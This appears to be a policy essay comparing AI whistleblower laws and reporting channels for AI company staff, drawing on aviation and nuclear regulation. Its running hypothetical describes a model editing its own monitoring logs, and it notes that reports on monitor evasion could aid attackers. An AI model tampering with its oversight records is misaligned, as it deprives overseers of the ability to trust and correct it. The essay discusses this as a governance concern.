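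In May 2025 Senator Charles Grassley, two other Republicans and three Democrats introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with power to act. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs, and an employer could not use an arbitration clause to avoid them.

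The bill's phrase about responding appropriately is a serious flaw. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that it has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and that an employee would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response. An employer could use any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence. Gitau and colleagues work for whistleblower advocacy groups, and they overstate the burden a little, since the bill would protect an employee who reasonably believed that the response was inadequate.

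The wording creates another problem because a first warning often comes before the company has had a chance to respond. If Ines tells her manager about the logs on Thursday and the manager fires her that afternoon, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond to anything. An employee would be safer waiting until the company had failed to respond, although an early warning is more useful. Congress could solve both problems by deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend.

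The bill's protection also depends on a short filing deadline. An employee could sue in federal court up to six years after the retaliation, but only after filing a complaint with the Labor Department and waiting 180 days for a decision. Those complaints would follow the procedure for airline whistleblowers, which allows 90 days to file. On a plain reading, someone who waited four months could lose the chance both to file a complaint and to sue. Many early Sarbanes-Oxley claims failed because employees missed a 90-day deadline.

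Gitau and colleagues find other gaps in the bill. It does not cover reports that a company broke a state AI law, although states have legislated faster than Congress. It does not address work visas, so an employee on one could still fear that losing their job would mean leaving the country. Courts have not settled whether double back pay would include unvested shares. Median self-reported pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. A remedy that excluded equity could therefore miss around half of an engineer's lost pay.

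### Where the federal proposals stand

The bill has bipartisan sponsors. Senator Coons, its Democratic sponsor, argues for it on the grounds that technology companies know far more about their products' dangers than regulators or the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). LawAI judged that the bill met almost all the criteria LawAI had set out for a good AI whistleblower law. Twenty-two groups wrote in support to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

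Grassley and Coons also tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They submitted their amendment on 24 June, and the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which left it available for a later vote but did not adopt it (Congressional Record, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but the text of S. 1792 already covers them.

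By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the latest Senate version came from the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Neither the amendment nor S. 1792 appears to have become law by early December 2026.

A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act contains its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues regard it as a step forward "to an extent" but rate Grassley's bill more highly.

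Three other proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, would set up a federal regulator for advanced AI. None was law on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They could help insiders even without a whistleblower clause, because they would make some dangerous conduct illegal. The MONITOR bill, for example, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If Congress passed both that bill and S. 1792, S. 1792 would protect an employee who reported an unapproved release, because the release would break federal law.

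Even many supporters of AI regulation have not made whistleblower protection their first priority. In September 2026 twenty organisations sent Senate leaders their minimum demands for a federal AI law, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked for binding standards, independent audits and respect for state laws, and mentioned whistleblower protections among other measures that deserved attention. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked his OpenAI shares to speak freely, was one of the individual signatories. This order of priorities is defensible, because binding standards would also give employees more violations to report. But Congress was making little progress on binding standards either. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

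### Four disclosures compared

Four invented cases show how these laws differ in practice. In the first two, a large developer skips a safety test that it promised in its published framework. A member of the risk team reports this to the state in the first case, and an engineer who works on something else reports it in the second. In the third, a researcher tells an outside evaluator that the company monitors its models poorly. In the fourth, a researcher warns the public about a plan that is dangerous but legal. In the table, each speaker is assumed to be an employee working where the law in question applies.

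| Disclosure | California | New York | S. 1792, if passed | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-team member reports skipped test to the state | Protected | Protected if it suggests a violation or a substantial and specific danger | Doubtful | Protected if skipping the test breaches the AI Act |
| Other engineer reports the same | Protected | Same | Doubtful | Same |
| Researcher tells an outside evaluator of weak monitoring | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Usually not protected |
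| Researcher publicly warns of a lawful plan | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Usually not protected |

California treats the risk-team member and the engineer alike only because the company had promised in its framework to run the test. Breaking that promise violates SB 53, and any employee can report a violation. If the framework had never mentioned the test, the risk-team member would be protected only with reasonable cause to believe that skipping it created a catastrophic danger, and the engineer would have no protection even with the same evidence. A company can therefore reduce what most of its staff can safely report by promising less.

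S. 1792 might not protect either employee because it does not cover violations of state law. They would have to argue that skipping the test was a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. The bill protects reports to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", which could include a state agency, but Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add state officials explicitly.

The third researcher is unprotected because of who received the warning. An evaluator such as METR is a private organisation with no authority over the researcher, even if it understands the problem better than anyone in government. The law might protect the researcher for taking the same facts to the head of safety or the Attorney General. This gap could affect two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, who say the company objected to their contact with outside safety organisations. The Defend Trade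 Secrets Act would not help either, since its immunity covers confidential reports to officials and lawyers.

People who work for an evaluator may notice that a developer has misreported its test results, but the developer does not employ them. Gitau and colleagues say that S. 1792 would leave them out, and LawAI finds no protection for them in SB 53. European law is more likely to cover them if they work under a contract with the developer. In September 2026 California created a system for certifying independent AI evaluators, which makes it harder to justify leaving their staff out of SB 53.

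European law comes closest to protecting researchers who go public. The EU's whistleblower directive covers public disclosure if official channels have failed to act in time, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. But the information must still concern a breach of EU law or conduct that defeats the law's purpose, so the directive does not cover warnings about dangers that involve neither.

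### The argument over narrow coverage

Before California's law passed, amendments removed contractors from its whistleblower protections and cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Contractors do much of the work of attacking models to find their weaknesses, so excluding them removed protection from people who are well placed to see a danger. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are an employee, but few people would want to risk their career on that argument.

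Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that the late amendments left much less protection than supporters had wanted. The criticism is fair for warnings about lawful dangers, but "illusion" is too strong for a law that lets any employee report a broken safety commitment. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also objects to the narrow definition of a covered employee and to the lack of a proper set of remedies. It is right about the definition, but the complaint about remedies is harder to accept because the statute provides for legal fees, court orders and a favourable burden of proof.

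LawAI offers one argument for limiting who can report, which is that people responsible for handling safety incidents are best placed to judge them, so their reports will be better informed. It also lists the limit among the law's weaknesses. Expert reports deserve to be taken seriously, but that is a weak reason to let a company punish everyone else who reports. Although a mistaken report wastes some of an investigator's time, an engineer who keeps the computers running may know nothing about biological weapons and still be the only person to notice that a test never ran.

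The definition of "covered employee" may be broader than critics fear. Critical safety incidents include the theft of model weights that causes a loss of property, so LawAI suggests that anyone responsible for information security might be covered. But a court could also limit the term to a small part of the safety team. Until a court decides, a company can adopt the narrow reading, and employees can't be sure whether the law protects them.

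Employers have a better argument for a high threshold of harm. AI staff constantly disagree about risk, and a company should not have to produce clear and convincing evidence whenever it dismisses someone who once called a product unsafe. But a requirement of more than 50 victims is a poor way to exclude trivial complaints. People who find a new kind of danger usually cannot estimate how many it might hurt, and LawAI worries that this uncertainty will deter them from reporting it. The older test of a substantial and specific danger also excludes vague or minor complaints, and employees can apply it without estimating the number of victims.

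Public warnings raise a harder question because nobody can take them back. A researcher who explains exactly how a model evades its monitors may help an attacker do the same. Gitau and colleagues would therefore protect public disclosure only if official channels had failed, would be futile or would lead to retaliation, or if the danger was imminent and serious. They would not protect public disclosure of classified information.

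Federal employees already have some protection for disclosing information directly to the public, although such disclosure has been described as unprecedented in American law. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal whom the government had fired for telling a reporter about a plan to cut security on overnight flights despite a hijacking threat. The Court held that no statute specifically prohibited his disclosure, so the whistleblower law could protect it. AI company employees have no comparable right to tell a reporter about an equally dangerous plan.

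## Reporting channels for AI company staff

Even a legally protected warning achieves little unless someone competent investigates it. Whether anyone does depends on the reporting channel, a defined route for taking a concern to someone with a duty to examine it. Aviation and nuclear power have well-documented channels, and some AI companies have begun to publish their own.

### From a concern to an examined claim

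When Ines, the invented engineer whose model edited its own monitoring logs, writes to her manager, she has only a concern. It becomes an examined claim once somebody able to test it has studied the logs and recorded what they found. For that to happen, she needs:

- a recipient who understands the logs and can demand more of them
- independence, so that the manager she disagrees with does not decide whether she is right
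- confidentiality about who made the report
- a deadline that falls before the decision she is worried about
- a reply that gives reasons
- a route upward if she thinks the reasons are bad

Confidentiality and independence mainly reduce fear, while a reasoned reply and an appeal make speaking up seem less futile. The deadline is easy to overlook, but Ines's company plans to let the model change its own training code on Monday, so even an excellent review would come too late for her if it ended in March.

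### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a ridge while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but according to NASA (2021), there was no mechanism for sharing such information with other airlines. According to *Secret is safe*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), United did tell the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the FAA didn't know what to do with the information. Either way, the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

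The FAA set up its own reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. Pilots had good reason not to report, since the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences. Their union insisted that somebody else receive the reports. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over in April 1976. The FAA helps pay for the system and grants the immunity, while NASA manages it and funds its director.

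If a pilot misreads a chart, flies at the wrong altitude and reports it to NASA within 10 days, the FAA can still record a violation but will not fine or suspend her. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, she must have broken the rule inadvertently, and the FAA must not have found a violation against her in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or incidents that show she is unqualified to fly.

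Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. They then send back the strip of the form with the reporter's name, as proof of reporting, and eventually destroy the original. In the public database, "ZZZ" replaces the name of the airport. According to AOPA, the programme says it has never exposed a reporter's identity.

By the end of 2023, the system had received 2,068,784 reports, including 106,087 that year. Analysts had issued 7,436 safety alerts, roughly one for every 278 reports. AOPA found that about 42% of reports involve no broken rule, so many pilots file without needing immunity.

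The system's main weakness is that NASA cannot order anyone to fix anything. It sends an alert to an airport or the FAA and relies on their cooperation. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots might miss in bad weather, and the operators of a solar plant in the California desert repositioned mirrors that were dazzling pilots. NASA's briefing gives examples like these but no success rate, so it is hard to know how often alerts lead to changes.

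### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power, has a channel for its own staff that is better suited to disputes between experts. Employees can take a concern to any manager, up to the commissioners, or formally object to a draft while colleagues are still reviewing it (NRC 2014). Once the agency has adopted a position, they can file a "differing professional opinion".

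Suppose an NRC engineer, Ruth, thinks the agency has approved an unsafe valve. Under the rules in NRC (2023), she describes the agency's position, her objection and what might happen if she is right. She also rates how urgent the matter is and can suggest experts for the review panel. A programme manager screens the filing within 10 business days and may first try to broker an agreement. If there is no agreement, a panel of experts who had no part in the original decision examines her claim, and a senior official decides and gives her the reasons.

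The NRC aims to finish this within 135 business days. If Ruth appeals to the agency's top official or the commissioners, the target is another 77, for a total of about ten months. The programme manager must also tell senior officials about any filing that suggests an immediate danger, so they can act before the panel finishes.

If Ruth wants to hide her identity, a manager can file for her and relay messages. Entirely anonymous filings go to a different programme. She gets working time to prepare her case, and she can ask the NRC to publish the file when it closes. But she must carry out work based on the final decision even if she still disagrees. Contractors can file an opinion but cannot appeal.

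Written objections, unlike spoken ones, also give outsiders a record they can request. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), members of Congress asked the NRC for formal staff objections filed during its overhaul of nuclear regulations.

Many NRC employees don't trust this channel, though it is excellent on paper. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, published figures from an internal study he had obtained. In a 2015 survey, 68% of staff said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of someone who met a negative reaction in the past year for raising a differing view. In a 2016 survey of people who had filed opinions, every respondent reported negative consequences, but fewer than a dozen people file each year, and Lochbaum concedes that only one may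 have replied.

Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC. The group also reports that only 15% of the agency's staff would use the programme to raise a safety concern. A survey by the NRC's own Office of the Inspector General supports the general picture, finding that employees worried about negative consequences from using either formal process. The NRC told Utility Dive that it considered an open environment critical to its success. The agency deserves some credit for measuring the problem, though it released the study with key figures blacked out.

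The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) makes the opposite criticism, that the resources spent on such procedures should be proportionate to the safety significance of the dispute. This is sensible for minor disagreements, since every panel takes experts away from other work. But with so few filings a year, the procedures can hardly use many resources in total.

### Chilled-work-environment letters

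The NRC also intervenes when workers at a nuclear plant seem afraid to speak. In January 2016 someone used a hotline to complain about operations at Watts Bar, a Tennessee plant owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). TVA's inspector general investigated and told the NRC, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *NTD Consulting Group, LLC's Assessment of Tennessee Valley Authority's Evaluation* (2017). On 23 March the NRC sent TVA a "chilled work environment" letter after finding that some operations staff may not have felt free to raise safety concerns and that people outside the control room may have improperly influenced the operators (NRC, 2016).

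The NRC asked TVA to find the root causes and submit a plan within 30 days. The NRC did not have to prove that a manager had punished a particular person. This makes the letter a rare official response to a chilling effect, which most anti-retaliation laws address only after someone has been harmed.

An earlier order about similar problems was already in force when the NRC sent the letter. About 13 months later, TVA's inspector general found that Watts Bar still lacked a proper safety culture (Lochbaum, 2017, *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*). After mediation in June 2017, the NRC issued a binding order, and TVA agreed to make changes at Watts Bar, two other plants and its corporate offices (Southeast Compact Commission, *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*). The NRC still uses these letters, and sent one to the nuclear company Holtec after an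 inspection (NRC, 2026).

### What would work at an AI company

Removing names works in aviation because one pilot is hard to pick out among 100,000 reports a year. It would protect Ines much less. Suppose eight people know about the six runs and two of them have objected to Monday's plan. A manager who reads an anonymous report about the runs would probably seriously suspect only those two.

An investigator can better conceal that Ines was the source by looking beyond her complaint. If an outside evaluator interviews all eight people every month and routinely samples the logs, Ines can mention the runs in her required interview, and the company may never learn that anyone reported them. This takes staff time and requires a company to give the evaluator access before anything has gone wrong.

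Other features transfer more easily. A separate operator matters at least as much in AI, because the executives who judge a warning often also decide when to release the model. Limited immunity would suit mistakes such as an engineer accidentally giving a model access to a system it should not reach. The company could promise not to discipline anyone who reports such a mistake within ten days, but still punish deliberate sabotage or theft.

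An expert panel like the NRC's would suit disagreements like the one between Ines and her manager, who accept the same facts but interpret them differently. At a small company, everyone qualified to sit on the panel may answer to the same executive, so at least one member should come from outside. The panel would also have to work far faster than the NRC's, because ten months is longer than some models stay current and Ines has only days.

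### What the companies have published

OpenAI has the most detailed public policy. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers contractors as well as employees, and lets them report any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm people, even if nobody has broken a rule. They can use an anonymous hotline through which OpenAI can reply without learning who they are. OpenAI also promises to protect people who report to an outside authority, whether or not they tell the company first.

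OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns is weaker than its procedure for misconduct. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within 2 business days and provide an update within 30 days, and its investigators gather documents and interview witnesses. The policy sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. Compliance staff consult experts and may take the matter to senior leaders or to the board's safety committee, but the process is "not considered a formal investigation" and is meant to check that the right people are deciding with enough information. Ines could therefore be told that the proper executive had approved Monday's plan, even though no one had tested her claim about the logs.

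OpenAI has a reasonable case for treating the two kinds of concern differently, because an investigator can establish whether someone took a bribe more easily than whether a model is too dangerous to release. But the difficulty of judging a model is a reason to use a technical panel rather than a lighter review.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations about its previous policy on raising concerns. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the new policy at least partly met eight of them. OpenAI had told AIWI that it was already revising the policy, so the recommendations may not have caused the changes. AIWI still found no appeal for employees who disagree with an outcome, no guarantee that the compliance team is independent of executives, and no published statistics. It also warned that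 a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court.

According to AIWI, the requirements that California's SB 53 adds include monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to officers and directors. OpenAI's policy does not explicitly promise either, though the company may provide them in practice.

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025 that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. Other misconduct falls under unpublished policies. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), anonymous reports go through an outside platform to the officer responsible for the Responsible Scaling Policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Both are company executives, so this channel is less independent than a direct route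 to the board would be.

Anthropic's policy is better than OpenAI's in two ways. It seems to let research partners and evaluation organisations report, and it commits the company to monitor the system through internal and external reviews. Staff can raise broader worries through an internal forum or an emergency alert system, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*.

Other companies have revealed much less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted in *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) that Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy and relied on Google's code of conduct. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said its policy was private because it applied only to its own employees. That is a poor reason, since people considering a job there would also want to read it. The Chinese developer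 Zhipu declined to answer. AIWI reported in January 2026 that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had still not published their policies.

None of these policies clearly lets staff take a concern to a private evaluator on their own initiative. OpenAI's policy lists only government bodies as outside authorities, and its examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties and unauthorised use of "alternative communication channels". The disputed dismissals of October 2026 showed that employees whose jobs involve talking to evaluators need a clearer rule.

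### Whether staff know and trust the channels

There is little good evidence on how AI company staff see these channels. AIWI's *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* (2025) describes interviews in which many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their employer's system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected that using it would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI doesn't give the number of interviews, and worried employees are probably more likely than others to talk to a whistleblower group, so the interviews don't reliably measure how common these views are.

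AIWI later developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its questions cover what concerns people could raise and what stops them. The results do not appear to have been published as of early December 2026.

Employees have some reason to be cautious about reporting internally. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, in which about 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, while internal reporters accounted for 95% of retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups. If they described the same group, people who reported internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the agency, but the true ratio could be quite different. Internal reporters plausibly do face more retaliation,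 because an employer can only punish a reporter it knows about.

### Government recipients

Unlike a company's compliance team, regulators can be independent of the company, and some can compel it to produce evidence. California's Attorney General runs a hotline that OpenAI's policy recommends for reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems. But a state attorney general's office may have few people who could interpret Ines's logs, and would need technical help to act before Monday.

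The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, is a better technical match. It launched an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. An engineer in San Francisco could probably send it a tip, but European law might not protect the engineer, and the problem might fall outside the office's powers.

Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and its members have a public platform, so it is well suited to complaints that regulators are failing or that a whole industry is concealing something. It is poorly suited to investigating a specific technical incident, such as why a model edited six log files.

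An employee with a technical warning might consider taking it to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the federal government's AI testing centre within the Commerce Department. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Government scientists often brief the White House, so the arrangement does not prove interference. It would still worry an employee whose warning could embarrass a company the president favours, or who fears being identified to political staff.

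A similar problem affects classified work. A June 2026 executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for which models need classified testing and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement and proposes adding federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres have secure facilities and cleared experts, and do not depend on developers for money. The proposal concerns testing models, but the same centres could examine a classified warning that Ines could not safely take anywhere else.

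### Evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluators such as METR are often the most competent recipients of a complaint. They know how monitoring fails and may already have permission to see the systems in question. But they work by invitation. A company can narrow their access or stop inviting them, so an evaluator that pursues an employee's complaint too hard risks losing the access it needs to find later problems. When OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact, METR declined to comment to NPR. It may have had good reasons, but employees cannot count on an evaluator to defend them publicly.

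Companies could reduce this weakness by signing contracts that let staff contact the evaluator directly and that cannot be cancelled while the evaluator is examining a complaint. The evaluator would also need a duty to reply, because at present it can agree with Ines and do nothing.

Outside auditors may soon give staff another way to report concerns. In December 2026 Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check the companies against. Each company will also choose and pay its own auditor, a familiar conflict of interest in financial auditing.

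An auditor could still be useful to staff because it has a reason to visit regularly and speak to many people. It should be able to interview employees without a manager present and take serious findings straight to the board. If the auditor reports only to the executives who hired it, Ines would gain little by speaking to the auditor instead of to them.

### Keeping secrets while checking a claim

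The best objection to all these outside routes is that reports can leak. OpenAI (2026) forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, and cites national security. Others could also use a report about how a model evades monitoring to build one that does. The risk grows with every recipient. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of a leak is about 3% with 3 recipients and about 18% with 20.

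That is a reason to limit what a report contains and who receives it, but staff can still report. The most useful technique is to say where the evidence is instead of copying it. Ines could tell an evaluator that already has access to the company's systems to look at six named runs from a particular night. The logs would stay in place, and the company would keep its own record of who opened them.

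Ines can also get advice without identifying her employer. Through AIWI's Third Opinion service, insiders anonymously put questions to independent experts they help choose. She might ask how often a fault in a test could make a model appear to edit its logs. The answer would help her decide whether her manager's explanation is plausible, and the expert would learn almost nothing about the company.

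A company could write such limits into its policy, along these lines:

| Recipient | What Ines shares | What she leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | A general technical question | The company, the model and the runs |
| Evaluator or auditor with access | The runs to examine and Monday's deadline | Copies of the logs |
| Regulator with secure systems | The logs, the plan and the manager's reply | Unrelated designs and model weights |
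| Public, as a last resort | The danger and the company's failure to examine it | Anything that would help someone evade monitoring |

The NRC already lets its staff file differing opinions that contain classified material, as long as they mark and protect the material under the usual rules. Classification determines who may sit on the panel and read the file, but it does not prevent the employee from objecting.

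Under these limits, an evaluator who sees only what the company's systems display may miss deleted records, and an expert who hears only a general question may give a misleading answer. Ines should therefore be able to leave a sealed copy of the evidence with a regulator or a lawyer, who would open it only if the company disputed what the logs contained.

### The press as a last resort

Journalists can reach the public in hours and do not need a company's permission. OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements within days of the agreements becoming public. AIWI describes another insider who publicly took concerns about violent and sexualised AI images to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate, which led to safety updates. AIWI also found that over the previous year, anonymous reports through journalists far outnumbered public disclosures by named insiders. Some of the anonymous sources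 may have tried other channels first and failed, while others may never have had one they trusted.

One argument against going to the press is that a reporter usually cannot test a claim about a model's behaviour and may have to rely on other insiders, some with grudges. A mistaken story may also damage an honest team, and publication cannot be undone. Anonymity gives a source limited protection when only eight people knew the facts, and American law offers sources little more.

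The 2024 Right to Warn letter accepts part of this case, since it asks companies to tolerate leaks only "after other processes have failed", as quoted by Axios. That condition is fair only if an employee can tell when a process has failed. Without deadlines, a company can keep a complaint under review indefinitely and call anyone who goes to a newspaper impatient.

The order should also depend on how much time is left. If a danger is months away, Ines should try the company and then a regulator before she calls a reporter. If she has good evidence that people will be hurt on Monday, and nobody with authority answers her on Friday, she would be justified in going public over the weekend. She should still leave out details that would help someone copy what the model did.
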